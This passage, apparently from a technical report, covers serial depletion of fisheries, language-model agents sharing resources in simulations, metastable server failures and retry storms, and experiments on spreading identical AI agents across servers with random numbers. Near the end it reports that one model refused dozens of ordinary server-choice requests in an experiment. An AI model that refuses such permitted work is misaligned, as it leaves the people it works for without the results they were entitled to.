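where $\nu$ is the reproduction rate, $\beta$ the catch rate and $n$ the number of boats in the zone, as a multiple of one port's fleet. With two equal fleets, $n$ averages 1. Dividing by $m$ and averaging over a long time makes the left side zero as long as the stock survives, which leaves

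$$\text{average stock}=1-\frac{\beta}{\nu}.$$

The fish die out if the catch rate reaches the reproduction rate. Moran and colleagues found the same threshold with an approximation and confirmed it in simulations. The threshold does not depend on how strongly the boats imitate each other, and the average remaining stock is the same whether they bunch tightly or spread out.

In the simulations with strong imitation, the stock swung, at times falling almost 30 percent below its average. Moran and colleagues conclude that even limited imitation reduces the total catch. They also describe how boats might follow one another into a nearly empty zone until it cannot recover, then ruin the second zone, which cannot support them all. Their equations cannot produce this when the catch rate is below the line. Boats take a fraction of the fish present, so some always remain and multiply once the boats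 leave. Permanent loss would require a minimum stock below which the fish cannot recover.

Some real species have such a minimum. Sea cucumbers release their eggs and sperm into the water, and when few animals are left, the eggs and sperm may seldom meet. Anderson, Flemming and colleagues (2011) warn in *Serial exploitation of global sea cucumber fisheries* that this can turn a decline into a collapse and that recovery may take decades. Pearl oysters in the South Pacific, which breed in the same way, had not recovered 50 to 100 years after heavy fishing.

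### Serial depletion at sea

The best field evidence that a crowd can exhaust one resource after another comes from fisheries. In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) argued that fleets and markets can deplete stocks faster than regulators respond. They used the economist Mancur Olson's term "roving bandits" for long-distance harvesters and buyers who have no ties to a place and therefore no reason to conserve its stock. Their main case was the sea urchin, whose roe Japanese buyers prize. After Japan's own stocks collapsed in the mid-1970s, buyers turned to increasingly distant coasts.

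The roving sea urchin fishery reached Maine in 1987. *North American Sea Urchin Fishery Management Strategies* (Sullivan, 1995) gives landings of 1.4 million pounds that year and 41.6 million in 1993. The stock then collapsed, and by the time of the University of Maine's *Report Examines Threat of "Roving Bandits" to Local Fisheries*, nearly all of the state's 1,500 urchin harvesters were out of business. Maine's lobster fishery held up. Bob Steneck, one of Berkes's co-authors, credits local harvesters, who developed a habit of conserving for later seasons.

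Anderson and colleagues tested for the same pattern in sea cucumbers, using catch records from 1950 to 2006 and regional assessments. New fisheries opened farther and farther from Asia, and those that opened in 1990 reached their peak catch five to six times faster than those that opened in 1960. Overfishing had reduced the population in 81 percent of the fisheries assessed. Within single countries, harvesters had also moved from near-shore to offshore grounds in 51 percent of fisheries and from high-value to low-value species in 76 percent. The typical catch rose and then fell almost as fast. However, this curve includes only fisheries that had already peaked or levelled off, so it does not show how many fisheries will decline, and catches can fall because of stricter rules as well as scarcity.

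Eriksson, Osterblom and colleagues (2015), in *Contagious exploitation of marine resources*, tracked the sea cucumber trade through Hong Kong between 1996 and 2011. The number of supplying countries grew from 35 to 83. Exports from the ten largest suppliers of 1996 fell from 4,481 to 2,445 tonnes, and their share of the trade fell from 92 to 43 percent. The total stayed roughly level because newer suppliers made up the difference, and farmed sea cucumbers and a switch to other species also helped. This resembles the fatal case of the five patches, where the harvest holds steady while the resources behind it fail. By 2011, more than 90 percent of the world's tropical coastline lay in countries that already had a sea cucumber fishery, so few new fisheries remained to open.

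Distance from Hong Kong explained the earlier spread, but among the 48 countries that joined after 1996, neither distance nor quality of government predicted when they started. *Sea cucumbers in a pickle* offers a mechanism that doesn't depend on distance. When a local fishery runs down, the world price rises, and people start exploiting untouched fisheries. In the minority game, a crowd drives itself away by lowering its own payoff, whereas here scarcity raises the payoff from the next resource.

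These cases are better evidence of serial depletion than of herding as its cause. Much of the movement was in demand. Traders looked for new suppliers, and people in each new country did the collecting, so no single crowd of harvesters went from coast to coast. Dozens of countries also supplied the market at once, and demand may have exceeded regrowth everywhere. If it did, spreading the harvest evenly would not have saved the stocks. Moran and colleagues raise this question but leave it open. The Patagonian toothfish is closer to a case of a moving fleet. Boats went from the Southwest Atlantic to South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, where the stock collapsed within a few years, and then to French and later Australian islands. But Eriksson and colleagues attribute part of that movement to tighter British enforcement and the discovery of new stocks rather than to depleted grounds.

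Collapse is not the usual outcome either. *Rapid Global Expansion of Invertebrate Fisheries*, which covers all kinds of invertebrates, estimates that in 2004, 13 percent of fisheries had collapsed or closed and another 21 percent were over-exploited or under restrictive management. About half had not yet peaked.

### Language-model agents sharing one stock

Experiments with artificial agents usually give them a single stock to share. This tests whether they overuse that stock, but not whether they then move to another and exhaust it too.

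*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish a lake for twelve months. The lake holds up to 100 tons of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. From a full lake, each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Several of the smaller models emptied the lake in the first month, and the best of the fifteen models, GPT-4o, sustained the stock for the full year in 53 percent of runs. When a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit joined a group that had learned to cooperate, the survival rate fell to 33 percent. GovSim also has a pasture and a river, which follow the same arithmetic, but each run uses only one of the three resources. These models are now several generations old, so the survival rates are mostly of historical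 interest.

Agents did much better when the prompt made them consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. When agents share a lake, the right action is the same for everyone, so agents that reason alike can all hold back. When they must choose between two roads, reasoning alike makes them crowd onto the same one. Copies of the same agent might therefore be good at conserving one resource but bad at spreading out over several.

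Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, tested groups of up to 256. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies, first in words and then as code, with instructions to be either selfish or concerned for the group. The code then played games of 20 rounds. In the game with a depletable stock, a restrained agent takes half of its equal share of the stock each round and an intensive one takes all of it. If a share $c$ of the agents is restrained and the stock is a fraction $s$ of its maximum, their rules give a stock in the next round of

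$$\frac{cs}{2}\,(3-cs).$$

When the stock is small, this is about $\tfrac32 cs$, so the stock can recover only if more than two thirds of the agents hold back. In a group of four, the stock settles at 44 percent of its maximum with one intensive agent and declines to zero with two.

Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instructions of higher-earning users. Welfare was measured on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0 percent) to the best (100 percent). After 2,000 generations, groups of 4 reached 91 percent and groups of 64 reached 15 percent. Willis and colleagues attribute the difference to chance in how groups form. A small group sometimes consists entirely of cooperative agents, and other users copy them because they earn more. This rarely happens in groups of 64, where selfish instructions came to dominate.

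The results also depended on which model wrote the strategies. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies did well whatever the mix of instructions and made up 84 percent of the final population. In groups of 64, they reached only half of the possible welfare even when every agent had cooperative instructions, so a test with only four agents would have missed this failure.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), in which groups of language-model agents overdraw a shared energy reserve, measures how far and for how long the reserve falls below the level at which it refills fastest. In the five-patch example, that level is 50 units. The patch under the crowd drops below it in the second round, one round before the catch falls short, so a designer watching the stock would have an earlier warning than one watching only the harvest.

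### Experiments with several resources to lose

At least one environment, HarvestPatch, gives learning agents several depletable resources to move between. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses this game, which is related to the one in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017). In the earlier game, independent agents learned by trial and error how much to take from a shared stock, and according to the 2017 paper, one clever agent could not prevent its depletion by holding back alone. In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches on a grid. An apple regrows faster when more unpicked apples are nearby, and not at all when there are none, so a patch stays empty once agents have picked its last apple, even if other patches still have apples.

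HarvestPatch has almost everything needed for a crowd to exhaust one patch after another: separate stocks, slower regrowth when stock is low, permanent loss, and agents that can walk to the next patch. A group can harvest forever if no agent takes the last apple in any patch, but the reward for this restraint comes later and only if everyone shows it. The experiment was designed to study agents' social preferences. To test whether crowding causes the collapse, a researcher would also have to record how many agents are in each patch and how long they stay, and compare a crowd with the same number of agents spread out.

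Separate stocks can also contain the damage, if users cannot easily leave. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) simulates harvesters on a grid. When they all drew on one global resource, they exhausted it in every run, and the whole population died after about 123 steps on average. When each area had its own resource, 98 percent of runs lasted the full 1,000 steps. Harvesters who overused their surroundings died out there, while others who held back and defended their territory survived and slowly spread into the empty land as it recovered. A mobile fleet can avoid dying out this way by leaving a ruined ground for a healthy one.

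## Checking whether an overload spreads and persists

A server can stop working when too many requests arrive at once, and its work then falls on other servers. If the overload spreads from server to server or outlasts its cause, a crowd can bring down a whole system, even though use does not deplete servers as it does fishing grounds.

### How failure moves from server to server

Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests per round, and total demand is 700. A load balancer, the program that assigns requests to servers, gives each of them 70. If one server fails, the other nine get about 78 each. After two failures the load is about 88 each, and after three it is exactly 100. A fourth failure leaves six servers with about 117 each, which is more than they can handle, so they all fail.

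That margin exists only if the load balancer can spread the requests. If a bloc of more than 100 requests always goes to one server and moves on together when that server fails, it will crash every server it reaches, even if others are idle. If it crashes one server per round and a restart takes ten rounds, ten servers are down at any time, which is every server in a system of ten but only a tenth of the servers in a system of a hundred. Adding servers therefore leaves more capacity for other users, but the bloc continues to crash servers.

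A much smaller bloc is enough when the servers already have other work. Suppose 34 of the 700 requests move together and the load balancer spreads the other 666 evenly. The server that the bloc picks has 67 other requests, so the bloc pushes it just past 100. Each failure adds to the load on the remaining servers, so the bloc overloads the next one more easily. Once four are down, the remaining six have 111 requests each and fail even without the bloc. The system survives if every server restarts after three rounds, because no more than three are ever down at the start of a round, but it collapses if restarts take four rounds.

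All of this assumes that an overloaded server crashes. If it instead handled 100 requests and refused the rest, the bloc of 34 would cause less than one refused request on average in the first round, and no server would fail.

Once the servers have crashed, a small cut in demand is not enough for them to recover. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its handbook for running large services, describes a service that works at 10,000 requests per second and begins to crash at 11,000. Lowering demand to 9,000 will almost certainly not help, because the few servers that have restarted receive all the requests and crash again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy at a time, demand has to fall to about 1,000. By the same reasoning, the ten servers that handled 700 requests without trouble might need demand below 100 to recover.

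### Overload that outlasts its cause

*Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "metastable failure" for an overload that continues after its cause has gone. Such a failure requires three things. The system must be in a vulnerable state, in which it handles its normal load but has too little spare capacity to recover from a shock. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a faulty update, then overloads it. Finally, a sustaining effect keeps it overloaded after the trigger ends.

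In a 2022 talk, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues illustrated this with retries, the repeat requests that programs send when an answer takes too long. A service can handle 1,000 requests per second and receives 700. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, answers arrive too late, and clients resend their requests, which raises the load to 1,400. When the interference ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. Answers are still late, so the clients keep sending everything twice. Much of the service's capacity is spent answering requests that the clients have already given up on.

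*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives a level of normal load below which this cannot happen. That level is normal capacity divided by the largest factor by which the sustaining effects can multiply load or shrink capacity. If retries are the only such effect and each client may retry once, the factor is 2 and the safe load is 500. With two retries the safe load is 333, and with three it is 250. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe. The service in the example was therefore vulnerable from the start, although it had 30 percent of its capacity to spare.

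Operators accept this risk because keeping loads at safe levels is expensive. A database that can answer 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache, a fast store of recent answers, handles 90 percent of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times as many requests as it can answer.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues tested how sharp the boundary is by briefly cutting the processing power of the main machine in a three-machine MongoDB database. Its clients waited three seconds for an answer and retried up to four times.

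| Cut in processing power | Duration | Normal load per second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Had not recovered after 500 seconds |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that failed, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 per second while successful ones fell to 600. A difference of one second, or of two percentage points of processing power, determined whether the system slowed briefly or had an outage. A stress test that stopped just short of that threshold would not reveal the risk of an outage.

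Such failures are rare overall but common among the worst outages. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues identified 21 of them in more than 600 public incident reports, including at least 4 of the 15 major outages in a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Retries sustained more than half of the 21 failures, and the most common duration across all 21 was four to ten hours. Many reports left out details, so some classifications rest on judgement.

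### The AWS outage of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that shortly before midnight on 19 October, a defect in an automated system removed the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Engineers restored the address at 2:25 the next morning, but new virtual machines still would not start.

AWS runs virtual machines on physical servers, and a management program must hold a current lease on a server before it can start anything there. The program could not renew these leases without DynamoDB, and many expired during the outage. When the database came back, the program tried to re-establish them all. There were so many that attempts timed out, and each timeout added a new attempt to the queue. AWS calls this a "congestive collapse" and acknowledges that it had no established procedure for recovering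 from it. At 4:14 engineers limited incoming work and began restarting the management machines, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

The delay then spread to other systems. New virtual machines came into service before their network settings arrived, so they alternated between failing and passing health checks. An automatic safeguard took working capacity out of service until engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m. AWS now plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove in this way. Virtual machines started normally again at 1:50 p.m., more than eleven hours after the original fault was fixed.

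### Predicting which systems will get stuck

Testing every combination of load, queue length and retry rule on a real service would take far too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly from AWS and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, starts with a rough mathematical model that runs in seconds. The model tracks how many requests are waiting and how many clients are about to retry, and shows which way both are likely to move. Engineers then check the settings that look dangerous in a simulation, in an imitation service on real machines, and finally on the service itself.

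Their example is a server that handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. In the simulation, a ten-minute surge to 15 requests per second left the server stuck if its queue could hold 150 requests, but not if it could hold only 35. A full queue of 150 means a 15-second wait, so every client gives up before its turn comes. With a queue of 35, the wait is at most 3.5 seconds, and the server immediately refuses requests that don't fit. The imitation service also got stuck with the longer queue, although retries made up a larger share of its traffic than in the simulation.

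*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to estimate recovery times. In its example, the server handles 10 requests per second and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and three retries. Without retries, a backlog of 100 requests would clear in about 200 seconds. With retries, the queue was still full 600 seconds after a surge ended. The model predicted that lowering arrivals to 8 per second would bring a quick recovery, and a simulation confirmed it. The safe-load rule would have required a cut to 2.5 per second, which guarantees recovery but turns away far more users than necessary.

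Alvaro and colleagues also prove that a full queue in their model eventually drains, because a long enough run of luck will empty it. A metastable failure is therefore not quite a collapse in the strict sense of a state that never repairs itself, though the difference matters little to an operator whose service is down for ten hours.

### How a retry storm differs from herding

Like agents in the minority game, clients in a retry storm follow similar rules and receive the same signal, in this case a late answer, so they act together without seeing one another.

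In other ways, a retry storm is quite different from the minority game. Its clients have only one service to use, and a late answer sends them back to it, whereas a loss in the minority game counts against the strategy that caused it and so tends to drive agents away from the crowded side. Retries can also raise the total, turning 700 requests into 1,400, while 101 agents in the minority game always make 101 choices. In the terms used for measuring crowds, a retry storm is a steady offset above capacity. Making the clients act less alike cannot remove it, because 1,400 requests arriving at perfectly regular intervals still exceed a capacity of 1,000.

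Herding and retry storms combine when clients can switch to other servers. Google warns against load balancers that avoid any server that has returned errors, because the remaining servers then take the extra load and begin to return errors themselves. Such a failure may not look like an overload. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) report an incident at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept rising and falling. They trace metastable failures to parts of a system that disturb one another as each tries to recover.

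### Remedies and what they cost

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. By itself, backoff keeps the crowd together. If 700 requests fail in the same second, all 700 come back one second later, and those that fail again come back together two seconds after that. Jitter, a random addition to each wait, breaks up the crowd. If every client picks its own random moment within the next ten seconds, about 70 return per second. Jitter is private randomness applied to timing, and Google advises always combining it with backoff. It also delays requests that would have succeeded at once.

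In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' simulated retry storm, backoff ended the failure. Having the server handle new requests before retries also ended it, without the extra waiting that backoff adds, but the server must be able to tell the two apart. Capping retries did not remove the danger. This agrees with the safe-load rule, under which even a single retry halves the safe load.

Caps on retries still matter, because retries multiply when one program calls another. In Google's example, three layers of software each make up to four attempts, so one user click can send 64 requests to the database at the bottom. Uber published a similar calculation in September 2026. If every service in a chain retries once and a service three steps down fails, that service receives eight times its normal traffic. Limiting retries to 10 percent of each service's traffic reduces this to 1.33 times. If, in addition,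 only the service that directly calls the failing one may retry, it falls to 1.1 times.

A retry budget works well when few requests fail, but it barely raises the success rate when many do. Suppose half of all requests fail and retries are capped at a tenth of the original requests. For every 100 requests, 50 fail, 10 of those are retried, and 5 of the retries succeed. The success rate rises from 50 to 55 percent, while the service gets only 10 percent more requests.

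Load shedding means refusing some requests so the server can finish the rest. It works only if refusing a request takes much less work than answering it and the refusal includes a signal not to retry. The users turned away lose service, sometimes for a long time. AWS began lifting its limits on new virtual machines at 11:23 a.m., nine hours after the database had recovered, and took another two and a half hours to remove them all.

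It is also hard to know how much load to shed. According to GitHub's availability report for August 2026, the software-hosting company first set its limits slightly too high to protect an overloaded database, then had to restore traffic slowly by hand. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues describe a Twitter service whose long queue filled its memory. Clearing memory slowed the work, which kept the queue long. Operators reduced the load three times, but the service recovered only after a restart. Limits on retries would not have helped, because retries were not the cause.

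Google adds that load-shedding code often turns out not to work because it rarely runs in normal operation. Google suggests deliberately keeping a few servers near overload to exercise that code.

A server that has just started is often slower than usual and has an empty cache, so full traffic can overload it again. Operators therefore use a slow restart, letting requests in gradually. This protects the server but lengthens the outage for everyone still waiting.

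### Have AI agents' retries caused an outage?

No operator appears to have published an account of an outage in which AI agents overloaded a shared service by deciding to retry. ACM's talk announcement *Preventing Retry Storms in AI-Assisted Microservices* (2026) warns that autonomous agents make retry storms more likely, but it doesn't report an incident.

In the closest documented case, a new peak in traffic overwhelmed load balancers in one of GitHub's data centres on 17 August 2026. According to GitHub's incident summary, reproduced in Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026), slow responses then triggered a hidden bug in the code editor VS Code. The editor repeatedly requested the credentials it needs to use Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. Requests to the service that issues them rose from between 7,000 and 9,000 per second to between 70,000 and 100,000. Most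 of GitHub had recovered by 16:36, but this service took until 21:02, and engineers had to block the requests and then let them back in gradually. The retries came from a fault in the editor's code, not from a language model's decisions.

Agents may have helped make GitHub vulnerable. In its May 2026 availability report, GitHub attributes its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic software development. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) describes the outage as fundamentally a capacity failure and reports 2.9 billion commits (saved changes to code) a month, up from 1.4 billion in April. Such growth uses up spare capacity, so a smaller shock is enough to start a failure.

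A language-model agent can also add another layer of retries. If it calls a failing tool three times before giving up, and the tool's software makes four attempts per call, the service behind the tool receives twelve requests for one task. A retry limit inside the tool doesn't limit how often the agent calls it, so a designer has to count attempts across the whole task or have the service refuse the excess. A tester could measure how many attempts each agent makes by making a tool fail on purpose and counting the requests that reach the service.

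## Giving agents different information and some randomness

Random delays keep clients from retrying in the same second. Randomness can also spread agents over several resources within a single round, and so can giving agents different information. Engineers developed both methods for servers long before language models had to choose among servers.

### Old load reports and the choice of two

*How Useful is Old Information?* (Mitzenmacher, 2000) models a group of servers, each with its own queue. Tasks arrive at random, and each picks a server independently. A task can use a list of queue lengths, but the list is out of date. One unit of time is the average time a server takes to finish a task.

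Sending each task to the shortest queue works well when the list of queue lengths is current, but creates a herd when the list is old. Suppose 100 servers run at 90 percent load, so about 90 tasks arrive per time unit, and the list is updated once per unit. If ten servers share the shortest listed queue, all 90 tasks go to those ten. Each receives nine tasks and finishes about one. The next list shows these servers as crowded, so the next 90 tasks go to the few that emptied in the meantime. Mitzenmacher compares this to a supermarket that announces a newly opened checkout, which soon has the longest line.

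Under a rule known as the choice of two, each task draws two servers at random and joins the one with the shorter listed queue. Each task has a 2 in 100 chance of drawing any given server, so even the server with the shortest listed queue receives at most 1.8 of the 90 tasks on average. Tasks that read the same list now compare different servers but still avoid the longest queues.

In simulations with 100 servers at 90 percent load, tasks using the choice of two spent an average of 3.23 time units in the system when the list was one unit old, 4.94 when it was five units old and 6.74 when it was ten units old. Tasks that ignore the list and pick a server at random spend an average of 10 units. Joining the shortest queue is the best of these rules only if the list is current or nearly so. At high load, it is worse than a random pick even when the list is only slightly out of date. The choice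 of two is best over a wide range of longer delays, until the list is so old that it carries almost no information and a random pick is better. At this load, that happens somewhere beyond ten units, and a straight line through the last two figures gives a rough guess of about 19.

A task could also break the rule and join the shortest queue on the whole list. Mitzenmacher let a share of the tasks do so:

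| Age of the list | Share of tasks breaking the rule | Their average time | Average time of the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.52 | 3.21 |
| 5 | 5% | 5.06 | 5.06 |
| 5 | 25% | 7.16 | 5.71 |
| 10 | 25% | 10.94 | 8.24 |

A task benefits from breaking the rule when the list is fresh. When the list is ten units old, a task does not benefit from breaking it, even if only one task in a hundred does so. Self-interest therefore supports the rule when the list is old, which is when herding is worst.

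All the rules also did far better when each task received a list of a different, random age than when every list was equally old, and joining the shortest queue no longer caused severe herding. Tasks that arrived together received different lists, so they picked different servers. Some tasks also received almost current lists, which probably explains part of the gain, since ages spread between zero and twice the average helped much more than ages spread between half and one and a half times the average.

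If all tasks pass through one central list, the list can add each task to its server's count immediately, even if it removes finished tasks only at the next update. The next task then chooses a server using the updated counts. In Mitzenmacher's simulations, this beat the choice of two when updates were rare, and a similar fix stopped queues from oscillating in TranSend, a real system. This method cannot help agents that all choose at the same moment.

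### How many servers to compare

Some production systems still pick a server at random, but comparing two or more is also common. *Balanced allocation* (Diwan, Raghavan and Upfal, 2026) simulated 1,000 servers at 95 percent load to find how many are worth comparing. It measured the age of the information in simulated events, with 2,000 events equal to about one average service time. The table gives the average number of jobs per server.

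| Servers compared | Current information | 1–2 service times old | 5–6 service times old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (random pick) | 18.8 | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 7.4 |

Comparing four servers is best when the information is current. When the information is five to six service times old, comparing four is worse than comparing two, because a job that looks at more servers is more likely to find one that was empty a while ago, and other jobs are more likely to find the same one. The longest queue then holds about 26 jobs with four comparisons and 19 with two. At higher loads, four comparisons remain better than two up to longer delays.

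Diwan and colleagues also tested a different kind of error, in which the scheduler could not tell apart two queues whose lengths differed by ten or less and picked one at random. Going from two comparisons to four still helped, reducing the number of jobs per server from 7.2 to 6.3. These errors occur separately for each job, whereas jobs that use the same old list all get the same wrong information.

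Comparing two or four queues also handles surges well. After four bursts at 14 percent above capacity, the average queue had grown from 19 to 32 jobs under random picks but stayed at 3.2 with two comparisons.

### Language-model agents at two servers

Simulated tasks follow a programmed rule, but in experiments that Ezaki and colleagues published in November 2026, 16 language-model agents made their own decisions. Each agent had one job to finish. In each of four rounds, it could send the job to server A, which handles six jobs per round, send it to server B, which handles two, or wait. When a server received too many jobs, a lottery decided which ones it accepted.

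In one test by Ezaki and colleagues, neither server failed and the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Each agent saw how many requests each server had received, served and rejected in the previous round. In each of the 12 groups, all 16 agents first chose A, which served six. The ten rejected agents saw that B had been idle and all went there, but B served only two. The remaining eight all returned to A, and jobs waited an average of 1.25 rounds. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the average wait fell to 0.83 rounds. A perfect split would finish eight jobs per round, with an average wait of half a round.

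Hiding the counts is not always better, because agents sometimes need the information in them. In another test, A was down at first and recovered in the third round, but the status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable. Agents who could see the counts could tell from a success at A that it was working again. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 20 percent of deadlines when they could see the counts and 74 percent when they couldn't.

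Telling agents what might change also helped them find the recovered server. A 69-word note explained that server A could start unavailable, recover once and then stay available. With counts visible and a compact report, the note lowered Luna's share of missed deadlines from 61 to 7 percent. A note of similar length that repeated rules already in the prompt lowered the share only to 52 percent.

### The best result for identical agents

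Once the agents know that A works, they still have to divide themselves between the servers. Ezaki and colleagues isolated this problem by fixing the earlier rounds in code. Nine agents had unfinished jobs and one round left, and A could serve six and B two. If $m$ agents choose A and the others choose B, the number of jobs completed is

$$C(m)=\min(m,6)+\min(9-m,2).$$

| Agents choosing A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
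|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs completed | 6 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Agents that can coordinate complete eight jobs. If all nine choose A, they complete six and leave B idle.

Identical agents that read the same text and choose independently all have the same probability $p$ of choosing A. To find the best $p$, consider moving one agent from B to A, and let $X$ be the number of the other eight agents at A. The move gains a job if A still has room, which means $X\le5$. It loses a job if it leaves a place at B empty, which means $X\ge7$. If $X=6$, it changes nothing. At the best $p$, gains and losses are equally likely:

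$$P(X\le5)=P(X\ge7),\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(8,p).$$

This gives $p\approx0.74$, where each side is about 0.345. The nine agents then complete 7.40 jobs on average, and complete all eight about 54 percent of the time. If each agent knew the capacities and the number of competitors but tried only to complete its own job, it would choose A slightly too often, with probability 0.81, and the group would complete 7.29 jobs on average.

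Independent choice therefore costs 0.6 jobs compared with coordination, and unanimity costs two.

### Five models with the same evidence

Ezaki and colleagues gave this final decision to 24 groups from each of five models. Every prompt included the note on recovery and a record of a request to A that had just succeeded. Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol sent all 216 requests to A, and Luna sent 215. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 212 and refused to answer four times. These four models completed between 6.00 and 6.04 jobs per group.

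Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did worse, with 4.88 jobs, for a different reason. Its agents used both servers in 23 of the 24 groups, but they sent 147 of their 216 requests to the smaller one. Gemini's loss came mostly from this steady offset toward the smaller server, not from unanimity.

Sharing the success record helped Sol, which completed only 2.12 jobs without it because its agents rarely tried A. For the other models, the record made little difference or did some harm, either because many of their agents already chose A or, in Gemini's case, because the record led even more agents to choose B.

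Telling agents how many others were competing did not break up the crowd either. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna's share at A rose from 71 to 92 percent when the status report was compact and fell from 100 to 80 percent when it was longer.

### The same numbers, shared or separate

In another condition, Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without saying what it was for. Sol's result rose from 6.00 to 7.38 jobs and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. The gain could have come from the agents receiving different numbers, or from having any number in the prompt.

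To tell these apart, the researchers drew 24 numbers and used each one nine times in each of two arrangements. In one, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other, they received nine different numbers. Each model therefore received the same set of prompts both times, and only the grouping differed. The table gives the jobs completed per group.

| Model | No number | One number for the group | Nine different numbers |
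|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 160 of its 216 requests to A when the agents in each group shared a number and 158 when they had different numbers. Gemini sent 142 and 144, respectively. The agents' average behaviour was almost identical, so testing single agents would have shown no difference. But nine Sol groups and 13 Gemini groups completed all eight jobs when their agents had different numbers, compared with no Sol groups and one Gemini group when their agents shared a number.

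Sol appears to compare the number with a threshold. In a separate test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7 and chose B two thirds of the time when it was higher, so agents given the same number tend to make the same choice. When the agents in a group shared a number, 17 of the 24 Sol groups sent every request to A, and the other seven sent most requests to B and completed only two to four jobs.

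Giving Gemini agents numbers, whether the same or different, raised the share of requests going to A from about a third to two thirds, which corrected most of the offset. Only different numbers also spread the agents within each group.

### Where private numbers failed

Haiku did not use the numbers, and Luna chose B in only 4 of 216 decisions. Opus refused 72 of the 216 requests that contained a number, and its groups completed an average of 5.71 jobs. The agents in Chong and colleagues' minority game also mostly did not use their private numbers to randomise.

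Ezaki and colleagues then told agents how to use the number. A partial rule sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and left the others free to choose. This raised Haiku from 6.00 to 7.33 jobs, because its free agents all went to A. It lowered Luna from 6.25 to 5.25 jobs, because 47 of its 87 free agents also went to B.

A complete rule told the remaining agents to choose A. Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs, slightly above the long-run average of about 7.37 for a threshold of 0.22, because the numbers drawn happened to be favorable. A threshold of 0.26 would average 7.40. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, Luna did no better under the complete rule than under the partial one, so an explicit instruction doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

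Unanimity also isn't always costly. If $n$ jobs remain, the servers can handle $a$ and $b$ jobs per round and $h$ rounds are left, sending everything to A loses

$$\min\{n,\,h(a+b)\}-\min\{n,\,ha\}$$

jobs. With nine jobs and one round left, that is $8-6=2$. With only six jobs, or with a second round, it is zero, and Haiku's all-A groups indeed lost nothing in those cases. A designer who sees every agent pick the same server should check whether that server has room before trying to separate them.

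### Identifiers as an accidental shared signal

Agents may use shared data as a source of randomness without anyone intending it. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four copies of a model to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The goal was for one third of the group to take part, and the loss was the squared difference between the actual share and one third. Each prompt also contained an identifier, a long string of digits and letters unrelated to the task.

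GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated the identifier as a number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent has a different random identifier, this works as well as giving each one a private die to roll. The average loss was between 0.041 and 0.051, near the $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23/4=0.056$ expected from independent choices.

When all four agents in a group saw the same random identifier, they all made the same choice in about nine groups in ten, and the loss rose to about 0.2. The expected loss is 0.22 for groups that always act unanimously and take part one time in three. Each agent still took part about a third of the time, so checking participation rates would not have revealed the problem.

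Giving agents different identifiers was not enough either. Many systems create identifiers that begin with the time of creation, so those created in the same millisecond start with the same digits. Converted to numbers, these identifiers all fell at about 1/157 of the range, below the threshold of one third, so more than 90 percent of the agents took part and the loss rose to between 0.37 and 0.39.

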